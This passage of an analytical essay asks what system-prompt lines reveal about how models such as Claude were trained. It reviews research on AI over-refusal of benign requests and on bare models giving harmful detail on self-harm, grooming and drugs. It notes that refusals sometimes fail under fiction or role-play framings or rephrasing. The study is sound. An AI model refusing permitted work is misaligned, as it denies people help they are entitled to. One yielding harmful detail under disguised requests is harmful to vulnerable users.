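When a user asks for lyrics the model knows, reciting them accurately seems like ordinary helpfulness. The Sony complaint gives an example from a public set of conversations that Anthropic used to train an early model. A user asked for lyrics, and the reviewer chose a candidate reply with the correct words of Leonard Cohen's "Hallelujah" over one with inaccurate words. The publishers present this as encouragement to copy. The reviewer may have been marking only for accuracy, but the effect on the model would be the same.

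Whether a recitation is lawful also depends on facts that the request doesn't contain, such as which country's law applies and who holds a licence. A bomb recipe is equally dangerous everywhere. But a song published in 1925 is out of copyright in the United States, while in Germany, if its writer was German and died in 1980, it stays in copyright until the end of 2050, 70 years after the writer's death. Some websites pay for the right to display lyrics, and Sony and Warner Chappell say that they have licensed songs for use with AI. A company with such a licence might want to build a lyrics service on Claude. A trained refusal would also apply in that service, whereas a refusal written into the claude.ai prompt affects only Anthropic's own chat product.

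The law is also changing faster than a developer can train models. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) finds no clear answer in American law on whether training on copyrighted work is lawful. Two California judges ruled for AI companies in June 2025, on different grounds. In September 2026 an appeals court ruled against a firm that had trained a legal search tool on a rival's case summaries, though the court noted that the tool couldn't generate new text. In *Concord*, the judge heard arguments on 21 October without ruling, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, music publishers square off on 'fair use' defence*. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that the judge complained she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of AI output in dispute.

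Within weeks, on 23 October, owners of 274 songs recorded by Elvis Presley sued (Fox Rothschild, *All Shook Up*, 2026). On 4 November a judge dismissed claims over more than 20,000 other songs but allowed the publishers to try again (Atkins, *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*, 2026). A company can revise a prompt after any of these events, but when Sony and Warner Chappell sued, Fable 5.1 was days from release and its training was presumably over.

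These are reasons why a developer might rely on the prompt rather than training to make a model refuse lyrics, but they don't establish that Anthropic did. Training a model to decline recent lyrics isn't especially hard. Anthropic told the court that it had long used guardrails and had later strengthened them, and it may well count training among them. Finding out what training contributes would require asking the model for lyrics without a system prompt.

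### Self-harm and disordered eating

Anthropic has published much better evidence about the restrictive lines on self-harm. The system card for Claude Opus 5 describes what the model did wrong without a system prompt, what Anthropic put in the claude.ai prompt to correct it, and how the model then behaved.

The bare model gave people at risk too much detail, in long and circuitous replies that Anthropic thought could overwhelm somebody in distress. It sometimes suggested substitutes for self-harm, or ways of making it less dangerous. Anthropic calls both approaches clinically contested and says research hasn't shown that they meaningfully reduce self-harm. The model also sometimes validated people's fears about getting help while urging them to get it, and it speculated more often than Opus 4.8 had about which mental illness a person might have.

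Before releasing Opus 5, Anthropic updated the prompt to tell Claude not to suggest techniques involving physical discomfort, not to name methods of suicide or self-harm, to be concise where appropriate, and to remember that it can't diagnose anyone. Anthropic says the prompt "meaningfully reduced" the unwanted behaviour. Opus 5 handled 90% of long test conversations about self-harm appropriately with the prompt, compared with 69% without it.

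Some lines in the Fable 5.1 prompt add refusals. One bars Claude from suggesting that people hold ice cubes, snap rubber bands or bite into lemons as substitutes for self-harm, because Anthropic believes that recreating the sensation reinforces the habit. Another applies when Claude helps a suicidal person make a safety plan. These plans often involve removing dangerous items from the home, but Claude may not name the items, in case mentioning them triggers the person.

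The bare model had a similar problem in conversations about disordered eating, where it often calculated calorie totals or body mass index to persuade people that they were eating dangerously little. Anthropic thought this was well intentioned and revealed no more than an online calculator would, but specialists advise keeping numbers out of these conversations. The company reports that the updated prompt helped here too.

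Under the Fable 5.1 prompt, if a user shows signs of disordered eating, Claude must not give precise guidance on food or exercise anywhere else in the conversation. This could easily block harmless requests. If a woman mentions that she has been skipping meals to lose weight, and later asks how many calories her teenage son needs for rugby training, Claude may well refuse to tell her. Anthropic seems willing to accept such refusals because it believes the numbers can encourage disordered eating even when Claude means them as a warning.

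A child-safety line has a similar origin. When testers asked Opus 5, without a system prompt, to research grooming tactics, it treated the request as well-intentioned and returned detailed findings that an abuser could have used. Anthropic says it addressed this through the claude.ai prompt, as it had for earlier models. That would explain why the prompt limits Claude's protective advice about grooming to general patterns.

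This is the clearest documentation of prompt lines that correct a trained model, and these lines correct it by making it say less. However, Anthropic compared the model without a prompt to the model with a nearly final version of the whole prompt, so it can't attribute the improvement to a particular line. Its own staff also wrote the tests and judged the transcripts. Still, they saw the fault before they wrote the correction, so nobody has to infer the fault from the prompt's wording.

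The Opus 5 findings also help to explain a later line in Fable 5.1's prompt, which says that Claude doesn't tell people that self-harm "works, helps, or does something for them", even if they say so themselves. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) notes that Fable 5 had no such line. Breunig is sure that Anthropic also trains for this, and he sees the line as an extra nudge against the model's tendency to please. His explanation was partly a guess, but Anthropic had reported in July that the bare Opus 5 sometimes validated "the potential functions underlying self-harm", which is very nearly what the new line forbids. Because Opus 5 is a different model, the match is only suggestive.

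If Breunig is right, the line supplements a refusal that training already teaches, so adding a refusal to the prompt doesn't necessarily mean that training left it out. The model may have learned to refuse but still agreed when a distressed person insisted that cutting themselves helped, because agreeing seemed kind.

### The drugs paragraph

Fable 5.1's paragraph on illegal drugs contains both kinds of line, since it requires the model to give life-saving information but bans dosing protocols. The Opus 5 system card suggests where the ban came from. Anthropic found that Opus 5 without a system prompt occasionally gave more practical detail about illegal substances than was needed for harm reduction (making drug use less dangerous without insisting that people stop). Anthropic had seen the same problem in earlier releases, and says the claude.ai prompt only partly corrected it.

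The ban on protocols therefore probably corrects Claude's tendency to give too much detail, which Anthropic had recorded. Nothing in the system card suggests that Claude had been withholding overdose advice, which supports reading the permission as a counterweight to the ban rather than a correction of training.

The benefit of the ban is less obvious, because Claude may send people who ask how much of a drug to take to TripSit and PsychonautWiki, which publish doses. Anthropic may reasonably prefer people to get these figures from a maintained reference rather than from a model that might get them wrong. By contrast, under the same prompt Claude may not justify giving technical details about weapons on the grounds that they are publicly available, and the prompt doesn't list other sources for them.

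## What each kind of line shows, and what else could explain it

To conclude from a permission line that a model refuses too much, a reader has to accept that the model declined legitimate requests on some subject, that the developer noticed, that somebody wrote the line to stop the refusals, and that the developer kept it because the model still needed it. The published prompt contains only the line, so the reader has to infer the rest.

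OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a complete sequence of this kind for the company's goblin instruction. It reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Staff traced the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which they had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors about creatures. The habit had spread to answers where the personality was switched off. GPT-5.5 was already in training when staff found the cause, and employees noticed goblins while testing it in Codex, so the company added the instruction to the prompt. A guess at this history based on the instruction alone would have been right, but the fault was unrelated to refusals.

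The first Claude prompt that Anthropic made public told Claude to help express widely held views even if it disagreed with them. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, said this permission line was there because Claude had been slightly more likely to refuse tasks involving right-wing views than left-wing ones. *What makes Claude Claude?* (Carrigan, 2024) reproduces her explanation.

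A line that adds a refusal suggests the opposite, that the model complied with some kind of request the developer wanted it to refuse, so somebody wrote a ban and the developer kept it. The self-harm lines for Opus 5 fit this argument well, because Anthropic described both what the model did wrong without a system prompt and the correction.

Both arguments rest on the premise that nobody writes a line the model doesn't need.

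### Whether the model needs every line

Askell's account of her own work supports the premise. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, she describes testing prompts on thousands of messages. She agrees with Fridman that each part of one long sentence about controversial topics served some purpose. She also confirms Willison's guess about "Certainly!", explaining that Claude had picked up the habit in training, that she wrote the line to stop it, and that Anthropic removed the line once later training had fixed the problem.

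However, outsiders can't always tell why a phrase was added. Askell wanted Claude to be more neutral on controversial topics, but early drafts of her instruction, which the public never saw, made it talk about how objective it was, so she told it not to claim objectivity.

The strength of a line's wording is also a poor guide to how often the model misbehaved. Askell said she doesn't mind if Claude occasionally opens with "sure", but she writes "never" so that it slips up perhaps a couple of percent of the time instead of 20 or 30%. An absolute ban therefore doesn't mean that the model had been doing the forbidden thing constantly. Similarly, permission to discuss "virtually any topic" doesn't imply that Claude had been refusing most topics.

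A bigger difficulty is that the model may need a line because of how the developer trained it, because of something else the developer included in its input, or because the world has changed since training. Only the first of these reasons supports a conclusion about training.

### Other explanations for a line

**A permission may offset a nearby prohibition** by stopping the model from applying it too widely. If so, the two lines should cover the same subject and tend to be added and removed together, and a model with neither line should behave well. Askell's explanation, as Carrigan reproduces it, includes a confirmed example of the reverse. The line about widely held views could make Claude treat fringe positions as one side of a reasonable debate, so she added another line to limit that effect.

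Willison read the Claude 4 prompt's line about giving ambiguous requests the benefit of the doubt as an attempt to restrain an overcautious Claude. The line comes immediately after a severe paragraph on weapons and malicious code. Anthropic may have added it because training had made Claude overcautious, or because it worried that the paragraph would.

The "default stance" in the Opus 5 prompt is harder to interpret, because it could easily be there to offset the prohibitions that follow it and Anthropic's advice to say less whenever a conversation "feels risky or off". The stance and the advice seem to have first appeared together in the leaked April prompt for Opus 4.7. But the published version had only the advice until November, so Anthropic evidently thought the advice could be used without the stance.

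According to Anthropic, Opus 5 over-refused more often on claude.ai with a near-final version of the prompt than over the API without a system prompt. This is the best evidence for the counterweight reading. If the stance corrects anything in Opus 5, it seems more likely to be the caution in the rest of the prompt than a habit from training.

**The line may be inherited from an older model.** Developers rarely write a prompt from scratch, and a line can remain after the fault it addressed is gone. One clue is identical wording in the prompts for models that the developer trained at different times. The "virtually any topic" sentence is a good candidate. Willison quotes it from the Claude 4 prompt of May 2025, where it came between a line on the length of answers and one on explaining difficult ideas. By the autumn Anthropic had moved it to the start of the refusal section, where it also appears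 in the Opus 4.5 prompt. The sentence may originally have described Claude's range and manner, and only later come to look like a comment on refusals.

Anthropic also uses the same lines in the prompts of several current models. Willison found that the published Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 prompts differed only in the product information and one full stop. Later that year, the Opus 4.5 prompt included a line saying that Claude needn't apologise to people who insult it, and Willison (2025) notes that Anthropic also added this line to the prompts of two models already in use. A line that appears in three prompts is weak evidence about any one of the three models.

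Comparing only two prompts can miss that a line already appeared in an earlier one. Breunig found that the Fable 5.1 prompt has a line against saying "genuinely" or "honestly" that Fable 5's lacks, and took it as a hotfix for a habit that Anthropic had failed to train out of 5.1 in time. But the same line is in Anthropic's prompt for Opus 5, dated 24 July, more than five weeks earlier. Fable 5.1 may well have had the habit too, but Anthropic could have copied the line whether or not it did.

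Developers do delete lines, so a line's survival is some evidence that it is still needed. In the same comparison, Breunig found that Anthropic had shortened its detailed rules about how many web searches to run from a paragraph to a single sentence. He suggests that newer models may follow old instructions too literally, which would be a reason to cut them. But a nine-word sentence about discussing topics factually seems unlikely to cause that problem, so it might survive even if nobody has tested Claude without it.

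A line may reflect **a change of policy or law after training**. The evidence for this is a prompt that changes while the model stays the same, ideally close to a dated event. For example, the November permission to help voters loosened an October restriction on Opus 5. Anthropic's pre-release tests found that the model refused almost no benign questions about elections, so the new line probably wasn't added to correct a reluctance learned in training.

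The date a line was added doesn't by itself show why it was added. The October prompt also told Claude, as the July version had not, to avoid repeating people's messages back to them and to avoid asking safety assessment questions of someone who may be in a mental health crisis. Both instructions look like responses to faults that Anthropic noticed after release, though the second could equally reflect new advice from specialists.

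A developer's view of what counts as a fault can also change. The Claude 4 prompt told the model not to explain its refusals, because explanations came across as "preachy and annoying". Fourteen months later, Anthropic listed as an improvement Opus 5's tendency to discuss why a request was a problem more often instead of flatly declining. Someone who read only the earlier line would learn that Claude gave reasons for refusing, but might wrongly conclude that Anthropic would always consider this a fault.

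Companies may also change a prompt for commercial reasons. Fable 5.1's prompt dropped a passage that discouraged users from relying on Claude and that barred Claude from asking them to keep talking. Breunig suggests that the passage had either made conversations end abruptly or reduced use of the product. He says he would love to see the data, which readers would also need to choose between the two explanations.

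"Claude defaults to helping" might be a public statement of character, written because Anthropic knows that people read the prompts it publishes. If so, the line should appear in the published prompt but not in the unpublished ones, and removing it should make little difference to the model's answers.

There is some evidence against this explanation for Claude. Askell told the Lex Fridman Podcast that she doesn't think much about publication while working on a prompt, and that she later realized a "NEVER" in capitals would go out to the world. She is only one of the people involved, and attention to the prompts has grown since. But the default stance also seems to have been in use in an unpublished prompt about six weeks before Anthropic published it, which suggests it wasn't written as a public statement.

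**The line may be a precaution** against a fault the developer saw in another company's product or only imagined. The anti-flattery line that Breunig traced to GPT-4o could be an example. If a line is a precaution, tests of the model without its system prompt should not find the fault, and there may also have been an embarrassing incident with another product.

A test can miss a problem because it is too easy. Without a system prompt, Opus 5 responded harmlessly to all of Anthropic's harmful single requests about child safety, so its long child-safety rules might seem to be only a precaution. The rules did have a purpose in longer conversations, where a simulated user tries to steer the model step by step. In those, the model behaved appropriately only 86% of the time without a system prompt, compared with 99% on claude.ai.

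**A correction for something outside the model.** Anthropic's classifiers can trigger an ethics or cyber warning in the middle of a conversation, and the warning might make Claude decline a question it would otherwise answer. A permission line could be there to counteract the warning. The Opus 5 prompt has one small instruction of this kind, which is that Claude should follow the long-conversation reminder when it is relevant and otherwise continue normally.

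If the product's additional safeguards caused the unnecessary refusals, the refusals would appear in the app but not over the API, even when the tester supplied the same system prompt. Anthropic's comparison with and without the prompt probably can't detect this effect, because the company ran those tests without the additional safeguards.

### How much a line should change the estimate

Several of these explanations may be plausible for the same line, so a reader can use Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, to judge how much the line should change their mind. The reader starts with the prior, which is how likely the claim seemed before the evidence arrived. They then compare how often the evidence would appear if the claim were true and if it were false. The more these two figures differ, the further the evidence should move the estimate. If the figures are equal, the estimate should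 stay the same.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 300 of 1,000 models over-refuse on some subject often enough that their developers would want to fix it, so the prior is 0.3. Suppose also that developers write a permission line for half of the models that over-refuse, and for a fifth of those that don't, for reasons such as precaution or habit. Then 150 over-refusing models have the line, and so do 140 of the others. If a model's prompt contains the line, the chance that the model over-refuses is 150 out of 290, or about 0.52.

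That is a real increase from 0.3, but the odds are still close to even. The increase also shrinks sharply if the line sits beside a prohibition, because developers might then write it to balance the prohibition for 45% of the models that don't over-refuse, or 315 models. The chance that the model over-refuses would then be 150 out of 465, or about 0.32, barely higher than before reading the prompt.

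A line is much stronger evidence of over-refusal if the person who wrote it says that the model had been refusing too much. We might expect a line with such a statement for 40% of the models that over-refuse, since many writers never explain their lines, and for only 2% of the rest, since writers are sometimes mistaken. If 300 of 1,000 models over-refuse, that gives 120 over-refusing models with such a line and 14 others, so a model with one has a probability of about 0.90 of over-refusing. Askell's explanation of the Claude 3 prompt is this kind of evidence. Almost no other line in Anthropic's prompts comes with such a statement.

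| Invented case | Chance of the evidence if the model over-refuses | Chance if it doesn't | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission line alone | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Line beside a prohibition | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Line with the author's testimony | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.90 |

With the same invented figures, finding no permission line should lower the estimate only from 0.30 to 0.21, because half of the over-refusing models don't have one. So the lack of the default stance in Fable 5.1's prompt is weak evidence that Fable 5.1 refuses less than related models.

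Permission lines in the same prompt count as separate evidence only if they are independent. Two independent lines of the first kind would raise the probability to about 0.73. But if a developer copied both from an older prompt, the second adds almost nothing, and the estimate should stay near 0.52. The lines in Claude's prompts are often copied together, so a prompt with many of them is weaker evidence than it appears.

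The estimate also depends on the prior. A reader with measurements showing that a bare model rarely over-refuses might start from 0.05, and the line alone would then raise the estimate only to about 0.12. For Opus 5, a prior closer to 0.05 seems fair.

### How bans differ from permissions as evidence

Bans more often have a cause that outsiders can see. The clearest example is the lawsuit that preceded the lyrics rule. Daily Journal's *Music publishers accuse Anthropic of pirating lyrics to train Claude* (2026) reported the suit on the same date that appears on Fable 5.1's prompt. A company being sued over lyrics might ban them even if its model rarely recited them. The suit therefore makes the ban weaker evidence about the model, much as a nearby prohibition makes a permission line weaker evidence.

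Pressure against over-refusal leaves fewer dated records. Fridman read Askell a Reddit question asking when Claude would stop acting like a "puritanical grandmother", and she was sympathetic, but people make such complaints all the time, and the complaints rarely match a particular revision. A permission line may therefore have an outside cause even if nobody can find one.

The prior is usually different too. A model trained to be helpful tends to comply with a request unless something stops it, so when a prompt bans something, it is unsurprising that the model would otherwise have done it. Over-refusal is a more specific claim, because it requires training to have gone wrong in a particular direction.

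The bigger practical difference is that over-refusal is harder to check. If the bare model recites a recent song when someone asks, that one answer proves that it can comply. A single unnecessary refusal proves much less, because over-refusal depends on how often the model refuses. Askell warned on the Lex Fridman Podcast that people often misjudge a model from one attempt. A prompt that worked two months ago and fails today might have had an even chance of working each time, and trying it four or ten times would reveal that.

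Ten attempts are far too few to detect rare refusals. If a model wrongly declined one benign request in 200, a tester would need to try about 600 different requests to have a 95% chance of seeing even one such refusal. The tester would need many more to measure the rate or to show that a permission line had lowered it.

One recital is enough to prove that the model can comply with a banned request, but a refusal on the easy check doesn't prove that the ban is redundant, as the long child-safety conversations show. To find out whether a ban has any effect, a tester has to try harder requests as well as obvious ones.

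The most direct test of either kind of line is an ablation, which means removing the line, leaving everything else in place, and seeing what changes. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex with the goblin instructions removed, so any user can run that test. Nobody outside Anthropic can delete a line from claude.ai's prompt, but a tester can send the published prompt over the API with and without the line. This test leaves out whatever Anthropic doesn't publish, which is a serious limitation for a line that may be there to offset something in the unpublished part.

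### Missing refusals and unreliable ones

If a test shows that a ban is needed, there are two possible reasons. Training may not have taught the model to refuse, in which case the bare model should comply nearly every time, even when the request is blunt. Or training may have taught it to refuse only unreliably, so it usually declines but complies with certain phrasings, in certain languages or late in a long conversation.

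Most of the prohibited subjects in Anthropic's tests look like the latter. Without a system prompt, Opus 5 responded harmlessly to about 96% of single harmful requests, according to Anthropic, compared with about 98.5% on claude.ai. Training had evidently taught it to handle the great majority of them. In several subject areas, its failures were concentrated in requests presented as mockups, fiction or role-play.

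One of the weapons rules in the Opus 5 prompt covers very similar disguises. Under this rule, Claude should treat a specification as the same thing whether the request is framed as fiction, a simulation or a document-editing task. Anthropic doesn't say that the failures it found involved weapons, so the match isn't conclusive. But a model that had never learned to refuse weapons requests would hardly need such detailed instructions about ways around the refusal, so the detail suggests that Claude does refuse them and that the refusal sometimes fails.

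It is harder to tell whether the lyrics rule supplies a refusal that training omitted or reinforces one that training taught unreliably. If training omitted it, Fable 5.1 without its system prompt should recite a current hit as readily as a Victorian hymn. If training taught it unreliably, the model should usually decline a direct request for the hit, then comply when the person rephrases or asks for one line at a time. The rule covers both tactics, which suggests that Anthropic expected persistence to work. But covering them would be a sensible precaution in either case, because a refusal that comes only from the prompt can also fail when a user keeps asking.

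## How safety training makes refusals too broad, and how a prompt line changes them

Anyone who reads a permission line as a correction assumes that safety training can make a model refuse too much, and that a sentence in the system prompt can undo some of this. Good experimental evidence supports the first assumption, though it comes mostly from small models. There is less evidence for the second, and in one experiment a prompt written to reduce over-refusal increased it in two of three models.

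### Learning the words instead of the harm

A common way to teach a model to refuse is to train it on harmful requests paired with replies that decline them. The pairs don't mark which part of a request made it harmful. If every training request that contains "kill" ends in a refusal, the model can get them all right by refusing whenever the word appears. A model that learns this rule will also refuse harmless questions, such as how to kill weeds.

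*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) showed that relatively few safety examples can make refusals too broad. The researchers added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, most of them refusals, to 20,000 general instructions and trained small open models on each mixture. With no safety examples, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions they checked by hand. Adding 500 to 1,000 examples made it substantially less harmful. With 2,000, it responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 safe prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?", from an early version of the XSTest collection.

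Scores on ordinary benchmarks hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the training set had too few safe requests that resembled unsafe ones. They also found that refusals could be too narrow. Models trained to refuse harmful questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", were more likely to follow harmful instructions, such as an instruction to write a guide to breaking in, than models trained to refuse harmful instructions.

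Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested more directly whether models learn to refuse the harmless parts of harmful requests. They had GPT-4o remove only the harm from each harmful training request, so that breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became legally retrieving documents from a filing cabinet. Before safety training, a version of Llama 3 that seldom refuses anything declined 3.6% of these rewritten requests. After training on refusals alone, it declined all of them. When benign examples had 80% of the weight in training, it still declined 71%.

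The refusals also spread to requests less like the originals. The loosest rewording of the filing cabinet request asked only how to obtain documents safely from an office. After the mixed training, the model declined 45% of requests reworded that loosely. These training recipes isolate the cause well, though they are crude and presumably no company would release the resulting models.

Larger models can be sensitive to wording too. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B refused to write a program that would try default passwords across a network for a cybersecurity competition try-out. It agreed when the researchers called the competition a "challenge" and cut a reference to training "cyber athletes". One example can't show how often this happens, but here the refusal clearly didn't depend on what the program would do.

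### Training the fault away

The obvious remedy is to train models on requests that sound alarming but deserve an answer. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, generated 16,000 such prompts in 44 categories. One model wrote prompts that sounded dangerous, another judged whether they were, and the researchers kept a prompt only if at least one model in a test pool refused it. A further check confirmed that each prompt was harmless, and people reviewed the 1,100 prompts set aside for testing. The example answers in the training set fully address the safe reading of the question and warn about the unsafe one.

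GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fully complied with less than half of the test prompts. The researchers had chosen prompts that provoked refusals, so this result doesn't show how often the models refused ordinary users, and both models are now old. Larger models didn't necessarily comply more often. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters complied with 78% of the prompts, while one with 405 billion complied with 56%.

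Zhang and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B, starting from the version without safety training. Trained on 12,000 general examples, the model gave useful answers to 57% of the benign test prompts. Adding 1,300 FalseReject examples raised this to 99%, and the model did at least as well as before on four sets of harmful requests. The 99% overstates the benefit because the training and test prompts came from the same process. On a separate set of hard benign prompts, the model improved from 45% to 65%.

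They also trained the same model only on general reasoning problems. This version answered 97% of the benign test prompts usefully, but it responded safely to only 17% of one harmful set, where the other versions scored 100%. It rarely over-refused because it had barely learned to refuse at all. The reasoning problems differed from the other training data in many ways, but the result fits the view that over-refusal comes from safety training and not from a general tendency of language models to refuse too much.

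Xue and colleagues found that the choice of benign examples matters more than the number. They compared about 22,000 general examples with 248 that they had built from the harmless parts of the harmful requests. With the general set, their Llama 3 model declined an average of 90% of requests across five benign tests, including nearly all of a set of school maths problems. With the smaller set, it declined an average of 29%, compared with 7% before safety training, and only 1% of the maths problems. However, the share of harmful requests it did not refuse rose from about 0.5% with the general set to 4% with the smaller one.

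Developers can also change what training rewards. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses GPT-5-mini to discourage refusals of harmless prompts and another model to score how helpful the answers are. OpenAI has gone further and no longer treats answering and refusing as the only options.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain the change with two requests to OpenAI's o3 model for the same details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 fully answered the request that read like an engineering exercise but refused the blunter one. It had been trained to judge the user's apparent intent, so the wording determined whether it answered.

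For GPT-5, OpenAI scored the answer instead. One score, *s*, runs from 0 for a serious policy violation to 1 for a safe answer. Another, *h*, runs from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, and includes credit for explaining a refusal or suggesting a safe alternative. The reward is *h* × *s*. In an invented example, a full but dangerous answer might score 1 × 0 = 0, a curt refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a general explanation without the dangerous details 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so training would favour the explanation.

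OpenAI used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users to compare two models that differed only in their safety training. The model with the new training gave safer answers when the user's intent was unclear, and about equally safe answers otherwise. In a separate comparison on 2,000 prompts, human reviewers found the new model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the old model's 30% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. They rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the old model's.

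OpenAI ran these tests on its own method, and they are weaker evidence about over-refusal than they first appear. Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than a point on a four-point scale, where the new model replaced flat refusals with explanations and alternatives. The gain was small on benign prompts, which are the ones that matter for over-refusal.

OpenAI also rewrote the policy that it trained the model to follow. The old policy required the model to refuse requests that too closely resembled asking for advice on wrongdoing. Under the new one, the model considers whether its answer would make harm materially easier, so it can give a broad overview of how car thieves work. Some over-refusal therefore comes from a model correctly learning a rule that was too broad, rather than from an error in training. A permission line could be correcting either problem, and you couldn't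 tell which from its wording.

### What a safety prompt does inside the model

A prompt can offset a trained refusal only by changing how the model processes a request. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) studied how prompts that urge caution affect this processing. Such a prompt might help a model recognise harm or just make it more likely to refuse.

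Zheng and colleagues generated 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions in pairs that shared a verb, such as how to construct a false narrative and how to construct a sturdy bridge. They put the questions to eight small chat models, with and without three safety prompts. Before a model produces any words, it converts its input into long lists of numbers called hidden states. They took the final hidden state for each question, reduced it to a few dimensions, and worked out the direction in which refusals became more likely.

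The harmful and harmless questions already formed largely separate groups without a safety prompt. Adding one moved both groups in similar directions, usually towards refusal, and didn't noticeably separate them further.

The effect of a safety prompt on answers depended on the model's training. Llama 2's chat model, which had extensive safety training, complied with none of the harmful questions even without a prompt. Meta's standard safety prompt therefore couldn't reduce its compliance any further, but it raised refusals of harmless questions from 4% to 21%. One Mistral model complied with 27% of the harmful questions without a prompt and none with Meta's, while its refusals of harmless questions rose only from 0 to 2%.

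Refusal probably involves more than one direction in a model's activations. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) groups refusals by their stated reason, such as safety or lack of ability, and finds that the directions depend mainly on the reason rather than the topic. A prompt line that reduces refusals on safety grounds might therefore have little effect on refusals for other reasons, such as copyright.

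### Whether a permission line does the opposite

By the same mechanism, a permission line should make an assistant less likely to refuse questions in both groups. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of this effect for a permission written in ordinary language.

The closest result is in the second half of Zheng and colleagues' paper, where they trained prompts to push harmful questions towards refusal and harmless ones away from it. These prompts were lists of numbers fed directly into the model, with no equivalent in English, and the training used examples labelled harmful or harmless. A prompt can evidently move questions in the right direction without changing the model's weights, but this result doesn't show whether a sentence like "Claude can discuss virtually any topic" does so.

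*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) provides better evidence about how permissive prompts affect answers. The study gave 13 models the same requests under system prompts with different priorities. "Answer" prompts favoured helping directly when it was safe to do so, and "Refuse" prompts favoured declining anything that might enable harm. The study tested whether prompts make a model better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones or only more or less ready to refuse.

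They used signal detection theory, which separates the two. If *H* is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and *F* is the share of safe ones, then

- discriminability is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), and
- the criterion is *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and about 84% becomes 1. A higher *d′* means the model tells the two kinds of request apart better. A lower *c* means it refuses more readily.

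The average criterion was 0.30 under Refuse prompts and 0.55 under Answer prompts, and it was higher under Answer prompts for all 13 models. Prompts had smaller and less consistent effects on *d′*. For a hypothetical model with these criteria and a *d′* of 2.4 under both prompts, switching from Refuse to Answer would cut refusals of safe requests from about 6.7% to 4.0%, and refusals of unsafe requests from about 82% to 74%.

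So a general instruction to be more forthcoming seems to reduce both over-refusal and warranted refusals. However, this comparison is between a permissive prompt and a restrictive one, so it doesn't establish how much the permissive prompt would reduce refusals in a model with no system prompt. The three most advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, also received only 28 to 30 requests each. A model that doesn't refuse an unsafe request hasn't necessarily helped with it, because it may have asked a question or offered a safe alternative.

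In *Please refuse to answer me!*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, how to kill someone in the video game *Call of Duty*. The most likely first word of its reply was "I", as in "I can't", with a probability of 61%. "Sure" had a probability of 0.4%. The model always chose the most likely word in these tests, so it would still have refused if a prompt had made "Sure" ten times as likely. A permission line could similarly have no visible effect on a firm refusal, but reverse one that was only slightly more likely than an answer.

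Qi and colleagues also found that a prompt designed to reduce over-refusal can increase it. When they tested one published by other researchers, refusals of harmless requests rose from 33% to 46% in Llama 3 and from 15% to 23% in Qwen3, and fell only from 41% to 40% in Gemma 2. A prompt that discusses false alarms about safety may also make the model more cautious.

A model may also need training before it can follow detailed permissions. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024) reports that a system prompt and a few worked examples weren't enough to make a base model (one without further training) follow complex rules about what to allow. If a permission line works well in a current assistant, that may be partly because the developer trained the assistant to follow such lines.

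### What loosening costs

Qi and colleagues' experiments give a clearer idea of the downside of loosening every refusal at once. They compared SelfCD, which lowers the probability of refusal words for every request, with their own method, AdaCD. AdaCD runs the model with and without the prompt "Please refuse to answer me!" and uses the difference to decide whether to lower or raise that probability for each request. The table averages their results over the three models.

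| Method | Harmless requests refused | Malicious requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 29.5% | 99.5% |
| Prompt meant to reduce over-refusal | 36.3% | 99.1% |
| Refusals suppressed for every request (SelfCD) | 21.7% | 93.1% |
| Refusals adjusted for each request (AdaCD) | 19.2% | 99.6% |

Suppressing refusals throughout saved about 8 in 100 harmless requests from refusal, and it also raised the share of malicious requests let through from about 1 in 200 to about 1 in 15. The selective method did better on both counts, but it alters the probabilities of individual words, which a sentence in a prompt can't do.

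Whether loosening refusals is worthwhile depends on how many requests are malicious and how much harm they could do. If an assistant gets a thousand harmless requests for every malicious one, SelfCD's figures would mean about 1,300 fewer wrongful refusals for each additional malicious request let through. That is an excellent trade if the malicious request is for a cruel joke, but possibly a terrible one if it is for a pathogen. A single general permission loosens refusals equally for both.

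A narrow line avoids much of this. Permission to describe the signs of an overdose should affect questions about overdoses and have little effect on questions about explosives, so the developer can choose subjects where a wrongful refusal would be harmful and a wrongful answer wouldn't. This reasoning is sensible, but none of these experiments tests it. Careful wording isn't a safeguard by itself. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that more explicit prompts made models more likely to refuse without reliably improving *d′*, perhaps partly because the most explicit prompts added a default for uncertain cases, which could be to refuse.

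Retraining can teach a model to better distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, which a general permission can't do. In the FalseReject experiment, wrongful refusals fell and safety held up, but Xue and colleagues' smaller remedy shows that this result isn't guaranteed.

### Patching first and retraining later

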